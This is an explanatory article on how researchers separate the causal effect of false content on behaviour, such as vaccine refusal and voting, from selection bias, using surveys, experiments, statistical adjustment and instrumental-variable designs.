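# Does False Content Change What People Do? Telling Causation from Selection

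## What it means to say that false content changed behaviour

Research on the effects of false content examines whether untrue claims lead people to act differently than they otherwise would have, for example by refusing a vaccine or switching their vote. Scholars have studied this question under the names of rumour, propaganda and misinformation, and have returned to it with each new medium, most recently AI-generated text and images. The main difficulty is much the same in each medium. People choose much of what they read and watch, so those who see many falsehoods usually differed from those who see few before either group saw any.

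In childhood vaccination, for example, belief in false claims is associated with skipping or delaying vaccines. In May 2026, KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, asked American adults about the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism (KFF, 2026). Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines for their children, 57% called the claim definitely or probably true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept up to date. An earlier KFF poll, covered in Axios' *Measles misinformation taking hold amid outbreak* (2025), grouped parents by belief instead. Of those who leaned towards at least one of three false measles claims, 24% had skipped or delayed a vaccine, compared with 11% of those who leaned against them. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* reports that people with more exposure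 to vaccine falsehoods were also less willing to take a Covid-19 vaccine, although finding the claims believable mattered much more than having seen them.

The fact that vaccine refusers saw more false claims about vaccines does not show that the claims made them refuse. One parent might have read that vaccines cause autism and then cancelled a child's appointment. Another, who had never trusted doctors, might have skipped the appointment first and found the autism claim appealing afterwards. Both would tell a pollster that they had seen the claim and had not vaccinated their child.

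### From exposure to behaviour

False content means claims that the best available evidence contradicts, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) uses a similar definition. Claims are judged against the weight of accepted scientific evidence "at the time", and intent is left out because it belongs to the speaker and is hard to establish. The accepted evidence can change. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the scientific consensus was that the virus spread via surfaces, and it later shifted to the air. True but misleading content is a separate category. For example, an accurate report of a death after vaccination can mislead if it omits how rare such deaths are. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues call this "paltering" in *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*.

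Exposure means encountering a piece of content. Asking people what false content they have seen is an unreliable way to measure exposure, because someone who believed a falsehood will not report it as one. *Misinformation of COVID-19 vaccines and vaccine hesitancy* acknowledges this weakness in its own survey. Belief is holding the claim to be true, with more or less confidence. Intention is what a person plans to do. In practice, researchers measure it by asking people. Behaviour is what the person then does.

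Much of the public argument treats a change in belief as if it were a change in behaviour. Adams, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, reviewed 149 articles from about a dozen disciplines and found that many relied on an unstated inference: experiments show that false content alters beliefs, it is taken for granted that beliefs drive behaviour, and therefore false content causes bad behaviour. They think the conclusion does not follow. Most of the studies they read measured stated intentions, or correlated the circulation of falsehoods with the behaviour of people in general. The one exception they allow is a priming experiment that measured how fast people tapped. The National Academies committee cites a later meta-analysis of 64 laboratory trials of health misinformation, none of which measured health behaviour directly.

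People often hear a false claim without becoming firmly convinced of it. In KFF's 2026 poll, 66% of adults had heard the autism claim, but fewer than one in ten were firmly convinced of it, and at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false".

False content can also change what people believe without changing what they intend to do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), unvaccinated adults saw an invented anti-vaccine headline either once or twice, about three days apart. Those who saw it twice rated it more accurate than those who saw it once, 2.56 against 2.18 on a five-point scale. Their intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine was no lower, averaging 4.84 on a seven-point scale, against 4.66 for those who saw the headline once and about 4.5 for those who saw only neutral news.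 Across the sample, people's accuracy ratings for the false headline had practically no correlation with their intention to get vaccinated. The timing may explain part of this, because the experiment ran in the summer of 2021, when most people had already made up their minds about the vaccines. It cannot show what effect the same headline would have had a year earlier.

The best tests of the link between intention and behaviour come from attempts to promote vaccination with accurate messages. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* found that asking people to think up arguments for vaccination raised the share who intended to get the vaccine by 2.7 percentage points. Uptake rose by 1.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from either zero or 2.7. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) found that a two-minute information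 video made online participants slightly keener on the vaccine. When a Californian health system texted some of its patients a link to the same video, they turned up for vaccination no more often than patients whose text had no video. Fewer than 21% of them had watched it, which may well be why it had no effect. In the same trial, telling patients to "claim your dose" raised vaccinations by about one point, although the phrase had no detectable effect on the intentions of people online.

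Behaviour has causes other than false content, many of them ordinary, such as forgetting an appointment or having no transport to the clinic. A falsehood may change what someone believes without changing what they do, and people may share a falsehood without believing it.

### The counterfactual and the two parts of a gap

A falsehood changed someone's behaviour if that person would have behaved differently without it. The counterfactual is what the person would have done without being exposed, and the causal effect is the difference between that and what they did. Tay and colleagues describe this in terms of two worlds that are identical except that one lacks the supposed cause.

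Nobody can observe both worlds. For a given parent, write Y(1) for whether she refuses the vaccine if she sees the false claim, and Y(0) for whether she refuses if she does not, with 1 for refusal and 0 for acceptance. Her own causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0). If she saw the claim, Y(0) is lost for good. Researchers therefore work with averages over groups, and the average they can always compute is the gap between people who saw the claim and people who did not. That gap splits into two parts:

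observed gap = effect on the exposed + selection bias

Written out, with E for the average over a group:

E[Y(1) | exposed] − E[Y(0) | unexposed] = {E[Y(1) | exposed] − E[Y(0) | exposed]} + {E[Y(0) | exposed] − E[Y(0) | unexposed]}

The formula subtracts and then adds back one quantity, E[Y(0) | exposed], the rate at which exposed people would have refused without seeing the content, so it requires no assumption about people. Selection bias is the part of the gap that would exist even if the content had no effect.

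In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 people who saw a false claim about a vaccine refuse the vaccine (40%), compared with 150 of 1,000 who did not see the claim (15%). Refusal is more than twice as high among the exposed, a gap of 25 percentage points. If 340 of the exposed (34%) would have refused anyway because they were already more distrustful, the claim's effect on the exposed is 40 − 34 = 6 points. The other 34 − 15 = 19 points, about three quarters of the gap, are selection bias, the difference that would have existed without the claim.

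Everything hangs on the 34, which no survey can supply. The 40 and the 15 are fixed by observation, and they fit very different stories:

| Exposed people who would have refused anyway | Effect on the exposed | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | −5 points |
| 15% | 25 points | 0 points |
| 34% | 6 points | 19 points |
| 40% | 0 points | 25 points |
| 45% | −5 points | 30 points |

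*Invented figures. In every row 40% of the exposed and 15% of the unexposed refuse.*

In the top row, the audience was, if anything, less inclined to refuse than everyone else, so the raw gap understates the harm. In the bottom row, the claim backfired and led a few more people to go to the clinic. The six-point effect is also a net figure. If the claim led 80 of the 1,000 people to refuse and 20 others to accept, the result is still 60 extra refusals. The figure applies only to people who saw the claim. Those who did not see it might have reacted more strongly, or not at all.

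### Rival explanations that can all be true

If seeing falsehoods is correlated with refusing vaccines, the content may have caused the refusals. The correlation may instead arise because people already set against a vaccine look for reasons to refuse it, or follow accounts that provide them. A third possibility is a confounder, a factor that influences both exposure and behaviour. Distrust of institutions, for example, can make a person avoid vaccines and also put them in the company of people who circulate false claims.

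Enders, Uscinski and colleagues (2022), in *On the relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs, misinformation, and vaccine hesitancy*, counted nearly a hundred studies that link false or conspiratorial beliefs about Covid-19 to less protective behaviour, and complained that readers often mistake the correlation for causation. In their own survey of about 2,000 Americans in July 2021, the psychological and political traits associated with believing the falsehoods were also associated with refusing the vaccine, so those traits may explain both. They also suggest that people may adopt a false claim after deciding, to justify the decision. Their data make both explanations plausible but do not show which is correct. The same associations would appear if distrust led people to believe falsehoods and the falsehoods then led them to refuse the vaccine. Enders and colleagues accept this, and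 expect that influence runs in both directions.

Statistical adjustment offers limited help. In KFF's 2026 poll, parents' beliefs are still associated with their vaccination decisions after controlling for factors like age, education and partisanship. But two parents of the same age, education and party can still differ greatly in how much they trust a paediatrician. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025) points out that an adjusted correlation can be interpreted causally only if the adjustment covers every confounder, and that omitting one can bias the estimate in either direction and by any amount.

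These explanations can all be true at once. A father who distrusts drug companies may search for problems with a vaccine, find a false claim, and go from hesitating to refusing. His distrust led him to the claim and would have made him hesitate anyway, but he would not have refused without the claim. Tay and colleagues compare such cases to a fire, which needs both a match and oxygen. If all 60 extra refusers in the invented example refused only because they were distrustful and saw the claim, then removing either the distrust or the claim would have prevented all 60 refusals, so it makes no sense to divide them between the two causes.

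For this reason Tay and colleagues reject the question of whether misinformation is a "symptom" or a "cause" of social problems. They argue that if it were only a symptom, nothing would change if all of it disappeared, which they find implausible. They are probably right, but their argument only rules out an effect of exactly zero for all false content taken together. It doesn't establish whether the 6 in the example should be 20 or a tenth of a point, and researchers still disagree about that. *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2024) maintains that the existing literature already demonstrates effects on important behaviours, whereas Adams and colleagues held about a year earlier that it did not.

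### What takes the content's place

"Without the falsehood" is an incomplete description, because a person who does not see a false post sees something else in its place, such as a football result, a health agency's advice, or the next false post in the feed. Each replacement defines a different counterfactual and so a different effect. To extend the invented example, suppose that 34% of the exposed would have refused had they seen sports news instead, which makes the effect 6 points. With accurate vaccine information the figure might be 30%, and the effect 10 points. With a different vaccine falsehood it might be 39%, and the effect 1 point. None of these effects is more correct than the others. Someone who wants to know what deleting one post would achieve probably needs the last one, while Tay and colleagues' world without any misinformation is a much larger change.

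To measure the effect of false content, experimenters have to choose what the control group sees instead. de Saint Laurent and colleagues used true, neutral headlines, such as one about Tom Hanks catching Covid-19, and avoided news of the pandemic getting better or worse. They describe an earlier study in which false claims for vitamin E as a Covid-19 treatment did not change what people would pay for it. The control group had read accurate claims for vitamin E in other medical conditions, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the falsehood. Showing the control group nothing is also a problem, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues note, because the two groups then differ in whether they received any information as well as in what it contained.

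### Designs that stand in for the counterfactual

Researchers cannot observe how many people exposed to the false content would have refused anyway, so they estimate that rate from other people or other times. Most attempts use one of four designs.

- In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the content, so that the groups would on average have behaved alike without it and selection bias averages zero.
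- An instrument is a source of variation, such as a news channel's position in the cable line-up, that shifts exposure and that researchers assume affects behaviour in no other way (the exclusion restriction).
- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, on the assumption that both would otherwise have moved in parallel.
- A regression discontinuity compares people just either side of a cutoff that determines exposure, such as a minimum age for opening an account, on the assumption that nothing else relevant jumps at that point.

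## Why people who see falsehoods already differ from those who do not

People mostly encounter false content through the sites they visit, the people they follow and the posts platforms recommend. Their existing beliefs and past behavior influence all three.

### How people come to see falsehoods

Some people choose outlets that publish more false claims. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tracked the web browsing of 1,596 Americans around the 2020 presidential election and used a language model to pick out articles about election fraud. Among Trump supporters, 53% of views of these articles were on untrustworthy sites, compared with 9% among Biden supporters.

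The same habits keep people away from corrections. Biden supporters saw an average of 14.3 articles that challenged fraud claims with evidence, and Trump supporters saw 3.5, although the two groups read about the same amount of news. Lavigne and colleagues reshuffled the data to see what would have narrowed this gap. It would have shrunk by 45% if both groups had got their fraud news from the same mix of outlets, and by 33% if they had read about fraud claims equally often. Picking congenial articles within an outlet accounted for only 3%. Trump supporters saw fewer of these articles mainly because they read other outlets or other topics. In a separate survey experiment, a fact-check reduced belief in false fraud claims, and the researchers found no sign that it worked less well on people who approved of Trump.

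People who see many falsehoods may also see fewer corrections than people who see few falsehoods. Part of the difference in behaviour between the two groups may therefore come from the missed corrections rather than the falsehoods.

The accounts people follow also affect which falsehoods they see. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. They looked for posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts posed as Americans. These posts reached people mainly as retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, rather than directly from the Russian accounts, and retweets made up 75–80% of the total by election day. Because people tend to connect with others like themselves,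 posts that spread this way reach some groups far more than others. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

Recommendation systems also make people's exposure to falsehoods depend partly on their past behaviour. Anspach and Carlson (2022), in *Not who you think?*, note that Facebook's algorithm will probably show more conspiratorial content to someone who prefers it, though they did not measure this. Suppose a woman skips a flu vaccine, reads about its side effects afterwards, and sees more anti-vaccine posts the following year. If she then refuses again, a researcher who looks only at the second year will find that she saw the posts before she refused, but will miss that her first refusal was part of the reason she saw them.

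In a simple causal diagram, where each arrow means "influences", the routes are:

- distrust → choice of outlets and contacts → exposure → behaviour
- distrust → behaviour
- past behaviour → recommendations → exposure
- past behaviour → behaviour

Researchers want to know how much exposure to false content changes behaviour. Selection bias arises because distrust and past behaviour, which influence who sees that content, also affect behaviour directly.

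### What observational studies found

Most research on vaccine falsehoods is observational. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, a systematic review, found 29 studies linking misinformation to vaccine hesitancy or negative views of vaccines, and three experiments that supported the link.

One of the larger observational studies, *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal* (Pierri, Perry and colleagues, 2022), compared American states and counties. The researchers collected 55 million tweets about vaccines from January to March 2021 and worked out where about 1.67 million of the users lived. For each state, they calculated the average share of users' vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility websites. States with a higher share had fewer daily vaccinations per person in late March (a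 correlation of −0.49), and the association remained after they accounted for the Republican share of the vote. They estimated that vaccination was about 20% lower in the states with the most misinformation than in those with the least.

These are averages for places, so we cannot tell from them whether the people who saw the false content were the ones who went unvaccinated. Pierri and colleagues also measured what people shared, and people who are already hesitant may share more anti-vaccine links. To look for the direction of influence, they used a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps forecast another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Misinformation helped forecast hesitancy two to six days later, clearly for counties but only marginally for states (p = 0.052).

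"Granger causality" is weaker evidence of causation than its name suggests, because it shows only that one thing helps forecast another. News of a possible side effect, for example, might set people tweeting the same day and change survey answers a few days later, even if the tweets influenced no one. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) raises a similar doubt about an earlier finding that misinformation preceded rises in Covid-19 infections, since both might reflect a general wave of discussion about the virus. Pierri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out confounding. Valensise, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) reported no correlation at all in *Lack of evidence for correlation between COVID-19 infodemic and vaccine acceptance*.

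Eady and colleagues had better data, because they could follow the same people over time. They compared each person's candidate preference in April 2016 with their vote in November, and found that people with more Russian posts in their feeds had not moved further towards Trump. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). They also found no meaningful association between exposure to the posts and political polarisation or positions on eight policy issues.

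Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the influence of any trait with a constant effect on how they vote, but not of things that changed during the campaign, and Eady and colleagues say their estimates may not be causal. They also counted every post from the Russian accounts that appeared in a user's feed, regardless of whether the user noticed it or whether its content was false.

A survey after the same election seemed to show a much larger effect. In The Conversation's *Could “fake news” have helped determine the outcome*, Gunther, Beck and Nisbet analysed responses from 585 people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012. They asked whether three false statements were true: that Hillary Clinton was seriously ill, that she had approved weapons sales to jihadists including Islamic State, and that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. Clinton received the votes of 89% of those who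 believed none of the statements, 61% of those who believed one, and 17% of those who believed two or three. After they adjusted for party, ideology, views of the economy and other factors, people who believed at least one statement were still 3.3 times more likely to have abandoned the Democrats.

The adjustment included how much each person liked Clinton and Trump, which weakened the association without removing it. Adjusting for dislike of Clinton was right if it had led people to believe the weapons story, but if the story caused the dislike, the adjustment removed part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The survey took place in December 2016, after the election, so some people may have accepted the statements to justify the vote they had cast, as Gunther and colleagues acknowledge. They nevertheless thought it "highly likely" that false news was enough to influence the election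 result, a conclusion their data do not support.

### False beliefs without exposure

Gunther and colleagues' analysis used belief in the false stories and had no measure of whether people had seen them. People can judge a false story to be true without having seen it, simply by guessing wrong.

In September 2020, Anspach and Carlson randomly assigned 1,079 Americans to see an imitation Facebook feed with only accurate political news or one in which two of the posts were false. The false posts described a plot by European Union bankers to bribe American election officials. The researchers had invented the story, so people who saw the accurate feed were unlikely to have read it elsewhere. Some of them still chose the European Union as the greatest threat to the election, or bribery as the method. Younger people, people with low information literacy and people with high trust in government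 were more likely to give such answers. Anspach and Carlson acknowledge that many of these answers may have been guesses. Even so, a researcher who treated every wrong answer as a sign of exposure would have blamed the false story for errors it did not cause.

Selection also returned within the experiment once people could choose what to click. Of the 540 people whose feed contained the false posts, 150 clicked on at least one. Of those who clicked, 24.0% named the European Union as the main threat, compared with 4.1% of those who did not. Everyone in this comparison had the same false headlines in their feed. The articles may have persuaded the people who read them, or people who found the headlines plausible may have been more likely to click. Anspach and Carlson therefore do not treat the 20-point gap as an effect of the articles.

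In Lavigne and colleagues' browsing data, about half of the Trump supporters opened no article about election fraud in the months around the 2020 election. Yet belief in widespread fraud rose among Trump supporters after the vote and stayed high. The data did not cover social media, apps, television or radio, and Trump himself was making the claims in public, so many of these people had probably heard them somewhere. Still, the finding rules out the simple explanation that Trump supporters believed in fraud because they read a great deal about it online.

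### Browsing data compared with a randomised article

Guess, Lockett and colleagues (2020) made both an observational and an experimental comparison in *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*. They ran three national surveys around the 2018 midterm elections, with between about 1,700 and 4,900 people in the first round of each. With participants' consent, they recorded web visits for one to three weeks beforehand and identified who had visited any site on a list of untrustworthy sites. They compared visitors with non-visitors, adjusting for party, ideology, political knowledge, feelings towards Trump, age, race and education.

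Participants in two of the surveys also each received one of three articles at random. In the autumn survey, one was a false story that the financier George Soros was sponsoring a migrant caravan, and another was a false story that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, had played a part in the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The third was a neutral piece about food.

| Outcome | People who visited untrustworthy sites | People randomly given a false article |
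|---|---|---|
| Belief in false claims | Higher for pro-Republican claims, lower for pro-Democratic ones | Higher for the article's own claim |
| Trust in the media | Lower | No measurable change |
| Gap in feelings towards the two parties | Wider | No measurable change |
| Intention to vote | No measurable difference | Higher |
| Intention to take other political action | Higher in autumn, no difference in summer | No measurable change |

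*Results from Guess and colleagues. The visitors' results are adjusted associations.*

The browsing data alone would suggest that untrustworthy sites reduce trust in the media. The experiment does not support this, and Guess and colleagues suggest that people who already distrust the media may choose such sites. This is plausible, but the two comparisons also differ in how much people read. The experiment cannot rule out that months of similar articles reduce trust, even if a single article does not.

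The results for voting were the reverse. Visitors to untrustworthy sites were no more likely than others to say they would vote, but people given a false article were more likely to say so, whether or not it favoured their own party. This makes it doubtful that the falsehood itself was responsible. The comparison group had read about food, and an accurate article about politics might equally have reminded people of the election. Guess and colleagues expect the effect to be short-lived, and they measured stated intentions rather than turnout.

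The usual audience for such articles may also respond differently than a random sample did. Guess and colleagues think that regular visitors may react less strongly than other people. An experiment on accurate information suggests the opposite. Lin and Tung (2026), in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, asked 1,066 people in Taiwan which of five Covid-19 vaccines they wanted to read about, then randomly decided whether to give them the reports they had chosen. People tended to choose vaccines that they already thought were effective. They also changed their beliefs more in response to reports they had chosen, after adjusting for how much each report differed from their earlier beliefs. If falsehoods work similarly, an experiment that assigns them at random would understate their effect on the people who seek them out.

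### How selection can hide an effect

Selection bias usually makes false content look more harmful than it is, but it can also hide harm. In Guess and colleagues' browsing data, for example, visitors to untrustworthy sites might have been less inclined to vote beforehand than others with the same measured traits. If the sites then made them as inclined to vote as the others, the data would show no difference. The data can't confirm or rule out this possibility.

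Effects can also disappear when the audience has little room to change. In Pierri and colleagues' county data, Democratic counties with more misinformation had more vaccine hesitancy. The relationship was weaker in Republican counties, and where misinformation was highest, hesitancy was around 30% in both kinds of county. The researchers suggest that this may be a ceiling. Republican counties had perhaps already reached it for other reasons, so further false content made little difference.

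Eady and colleagues' null result has a similar limit. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the Russian posts' appearances in people's feeds. The posts were also concentrated among strong Republicans, and someone who already plans to vote for Trump cannot switch to him. The study is therefore good evidence that the posts changed few votes among the people they reached, but much weaker evidence about how the posts would have affected undecided voters. Eady and colleagues note that the result could well have been different if the posts had reached other people.

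### How well statistical adjustment works

Researchers who cannot randomise who sees false content usually try to compare exposed people with unexposed people who are otherwise alike. When there are too many traits to match one by one, they can use those traits to estimate each person's probability of exposure, called a propensity score, and compare exposed and unexposed people with similar scores.

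Adjusting for measured traits works only if those traits cover every confounder and every combination of traits includes both exposed and unexposed people. If every strong Republican in a sample saw a false claim, the sample contains no unexposed strong Republicans to compare them with.

Accounting for every confounder is hard when content spreads between friends. Suppose Anna and Ben both distrust doctors. Anna shares a false claim about a vaccine in March, and Ben refuses the vaccine in April. Anna's post may have persuaded him, which researchers call contagion. Or their shared distrust may have made them friends, which researchers call homophily, and then led Anna to post and Ben to refuse. In that case, Ben would have refused without the post. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right, because Ben may not have had an appointment until April. Adjusting for distrust would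 help, but only if researchers had measured whatever brought the two together. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, cite Shalizi and Thomas's 2011 work on homophily and contagion for the point that observational data usually cannot identify influence between friends unless researchers assume that the traits they measured are enough to account for confounding.

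Eckles and Bakshy, who both had financial interests in Facebook, checked how wrong that assumption can be. In a large experiment, Facebook had randomly withheld some posts in which a user's friend shared a link. People who saw the friend's post went on to share the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook withheld it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The researchers then set aside the randomised control group and tried to estimate the counterfactual rate of 0.019% from 677 million cases in which people using Facebook normally had not seen a friend share the link.

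| What the researchers adjusted for | Estimated sharing without exposure | Estimated effect of exposure on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0046% | 28.5 times as likely |
| Age and gender | 0.0058% | about 22 times |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 0.0065% | 20.0 times |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same site | 0.0147% | 8.9 times |
| All of these and past sharing from 3,703 other sites | 0.0175% | 7.4 times |
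| *Randomised experiment* | *0.0192%* | *6.8 times* |

*Results from Eckles and Bakshy.*

Without adjustment, the estimated effect was more than four times as large as the experimental estimate. Adjusting for age and gender reduced this error only a little, but adjusting for what each person had previously shared from the same site removed most of it. With adjustment for thousands of measures of past sharing, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

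That is encouraging for researchers who have such records, but few who study false content have them. For vaccines, the nearest equivalent would be each person's history of accepting and refusing them, but surveys mostly record traits like age, education and party. Party probably predicts vaccination better than age predicts which links someone shares, so the error in those surveys may be smaller than it was for link sharing. For websites that few people had shared before, however, every version of the adjustment left a similarly large bias. A new falsehood about a new vaccine seems closer to that case, because there is little relevant past behaviour to adjust for.

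Other benchmarks provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Shadish and colleagues (2008) ran a trial in which some of the 445 participants chose between mathematics and vocabulary exercises and the rest were assigned at random. They concluded that adjusted results from people who chose can approximate randomised ones. But Eckles and Bakshy point out that the unadjusted results were already statistically indistinguishable from the randomised ones, so the trial gave no clear evidence of a bias that adjustment could remove.

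When researchers suspect that they have missed a confounder, they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented example from the previous section, 40% of exposed people and 15% of unexposed people refused a vaccine. Suppose that the missing confounder is deep distrust, and that it raises refusal by the same amount in both groups. Then:

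selection bias = (share of exposed who are distrustful − share of unexposed who are distrustful) × increase in refusal from distrust

If distrust raises refusal by 50 points and 5% of unexposed people are distrustful, the bias depends on how common distrust is among exposed people. If 43% of them are distrustful, the bias is (0.43 − 0.05) × 50 = 19 points, which leaves 6 points of the 25-point gap for the false claim. Under these assumptions, distrust would explain the whole gap, and the claim would have no effect, only if 55% of exposed people were distrustful, eleven times the share among unexposed people.

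This kind of sensitivity analysis is useful because it makes critics specify the confounder they have in mind. It cannot establish whether that confounder exists, and this version does not account for people who seek out false claims after making their decision. Researchers often judge what is plausible by comparing the hypothetical confounder with traits they have measured, which can mislead them badly. In Eckles and Bakshy's data, adjusting for age and gender moved the estimated rate of sharing without exposure from 0.0046% to 0.0058%. The true rate was 0.0192%, so the remaining bias was more than ten times as large as the bias the adjustment removed.

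## Instrumental variables and the conditions they need

Researchers who use an instrument look for something that pushed some people towards false content for reasons unrelated to their views. They compare everyone who got the push with everyone who did not, whatever each person went on to read. This way, they do not need to measure every confounder.

### How the estimate works

Suppose that a phone company upgrades the mobile network in half of a country's towns and chooses the towns by lottery. In the upgraded towns, 50% of residents see a false claim about a vaccine, compared with 20% elsewhere, and 13% refuse the vaccine, compared with 10% elsewhere. The upgrade therefore raised exposure by 30 percentage points and refusal by 3. Dividing the change in refusal by the change in exposure gives the estimated effect of seeing the claim:

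3 points ÷ 0.30 = 10 points

Write Y for refusal, D for exposure and Z for living in an upgraded town, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The general formula, which statisticians call the Wald estimator, is:

effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) ÷ (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

Economists call the top of the fraction the reduced form and the bottom the first stage.

An example with 1,000 residents shows why the division makes sense. About 200 would see the claim with or without the upgrade, 500 would not see it either way, and 300 would see it only if their town had the upgrade. Those 300 are the compliers, the people whose exposure the instrument changes. The upgrade didn't change what the other 700 saw, so the 30 extra refusals per 1,000 must all have come from the compliers, and 30 out of 300 is 10%.

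The result is a "local" effect, which applies only to compliers. The 200 people who would have found the claim anyway are probably its keenest audience, and the 10-point estimate could be much too high or too low for them. Researchers also cannot identify individual compliers, because someone in an upgraded town who saw the claim might have seen it without the upgrade.

This reasoning depends on four conditions:

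- **Relevance:** the instrument changes exposure.
- **Independence:** the instrument is unrelated to how people would have behaved anyway. The lottery ensures this. If the company had upgraded rich towns first, differences between rich and poor towns would have distorted the estimate.
- **Exclusion:** the instrument affects behaviour only through exposure. A faster network also brings accurate news and online appointment booking, and either could change how many people refuse the vaccine.
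- **Monotonicity:** the instrument does not push anyone away from the content.

Monotonicity gets less attention than the other conditions, but when it fails, the estimate can be smaller than the effect in any group. Suppose the upgrade leads 35% of residents to see the claim, while another 5% miss it because they start streaming films instead. Exposure rises by a net 30 points. If the claim raises refusal by 10 points among the people drawn in and by 30 points among those drawn away, total refusal rises by 0.35 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 2 points. The estimate is then 2 ÷ 0.30 = 6.7 points, below both true effects. The problem disappears if the claim affects everyone equally.

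Researchers can check relevance in their data, and they can look for signs that independence fails, such as upgraded towns having voted differently in the past. But *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that a study with one instrument can't directly test independence or exclusion, or use the data to tell a failure of one from a failure of the other. Researchers have to argue for both conditions from what they know about the setting. The same is true in television research, for example where local viewing habits shift audiences between the Fox News hosts Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson.

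### Why small violations matter

Suppose that 1 of the 3 extra points of refusal in the upgraded towns came from something else about the faster network. The claim then caused only 2 points, and its true effect on compliers is 2 ÷ 0.30 = 6.7 points. The estimate of 10 is too high by 3.3 points, because the division magnifies the stray point along with everything else:

bias = direct effect of the instrument ÷ change in exposure

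With a weak instrument, one that barely changes exposure, the same stray point does far more damage.

| | Strong instrument | Weak instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure without and with the upgrade | 20% and 50% | 20% and 23% |
| True effect of the claim on compliers | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Rise in refusal caused by the claim | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Rise in refusal caused by something else | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
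| Estimated effect of the claim | 10 points | 40 points |
| Bias | 3.3 points | 33 points |

*Invented figures.*

If the claim had no effect at all, the weak instrument would still produce an estimate of 33 points.

Even when exclusion holds, a weak instrument can make estimates unreliable, because the estimate is a ratio and chance variation in a small denominator changes it greatly. Researchers usually judge strength by the F-statistic, which for a single instrument is the square of the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, and by convention they accept an F above 10. With a weaker instrument, estimates tend to be biased towards the ordinary comparison that the instrument was supposed to replace, and the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow. Lal and colleagues describe an alternative, the Anderson–Rubin interval, which remains valid however weak the instrument is.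 For each possible effect size, researchers subtract that effect from the outcome and test whether what remains is still related to the instrument. The interval contains every effect size for which the test detects no relationship.

### Language and false stories in northern Italy

*Does fake news affect voting behaviour?* (Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe, 2023) uses language as an instrument to study Italy's 2018 general election. Trentino–South Tyrol, a region on the Austrian border, has a mostly Italian-speaking province and a mostly German-speaking one. Few people are fluent in both languages, and fewer than 10% of final-year school pupils are proficient in the other group's language. Fabricated stories about the election circulated in Italian, but the researchers knew of no documented case of such stories in German aimed at the region's voters. German speakers are about 0.6% of Italy's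 population, so anyone inventing stories for advertising money or votes had little reason to translate them.

The instrument is the number of Italian speakers in each of 292 municipalities. Cantarella and colleagues calculated it by applying language shares from 1971 to recent population figures. People might have moved to a town partly because of its politics, and shares from nearly half a century earlier are less likely to reflect such moves.

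To measure exposure, they counted likes on Facebook pages that two Italian debunking websites had blacklisted for spreading false stories. This measure is rough because someone can like a page and never see its false posts, or see them through a friend without liking the page. The list of pages in an earlier draft, *Does fake news affect voting behaviour?* (Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe, 2020), includes one named "Citazioni che ispirano" ("inspiring quotations"). Facebook's advertising tool did not provide local figures for every page, so for that draft the researchers estimated the missing ones from each page's national total and the pattern of likes across municipalities.

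Cantarella and colleagues also used an unusual outcome measure. They scored each party's populism by how many exclamation marks it and its leader used on Facebook before the election, giving more weight to posts with more likes and shares, and multiplied the party's votes by that score. A vote for the Lega, a right-wing party, counts as about 0.35 in 2013 and 1 in 2018, the reference point for the scale. A vote for the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party, counts as about 1.05 in 2013 and 0.47 in 2018. A municipality's total could therefore rise or fall without anyone changing their vote.

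German speakers, unlike Italian speakers, had long voted mostly for the South Tyrolean People's Party, so comparing the two groups in 2018 alone would have been misleading. Cantarella and colleagues compared how each municipality's vote had changed since the 2013 election. This is a difference-in-differences design in which language predicts who became exposed to false stories. They assume that exposure was practically zero in 2013.

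In an ordinary regression that didn't adjust for lasting differences between municipalities, each additional like was associated with 0.848 more populist votes, where one populist vote means a vote for a party as populist as the Lega in 2018. Comparing each municipality with itself in 2013 reduced the figure to 0.166, and adding controls for broadband, income and the size of the electorate reduced it to 0.124. The instrumented estimate was 0.145 (standard error 0.015), or about one additional vote for every seven additional likes.

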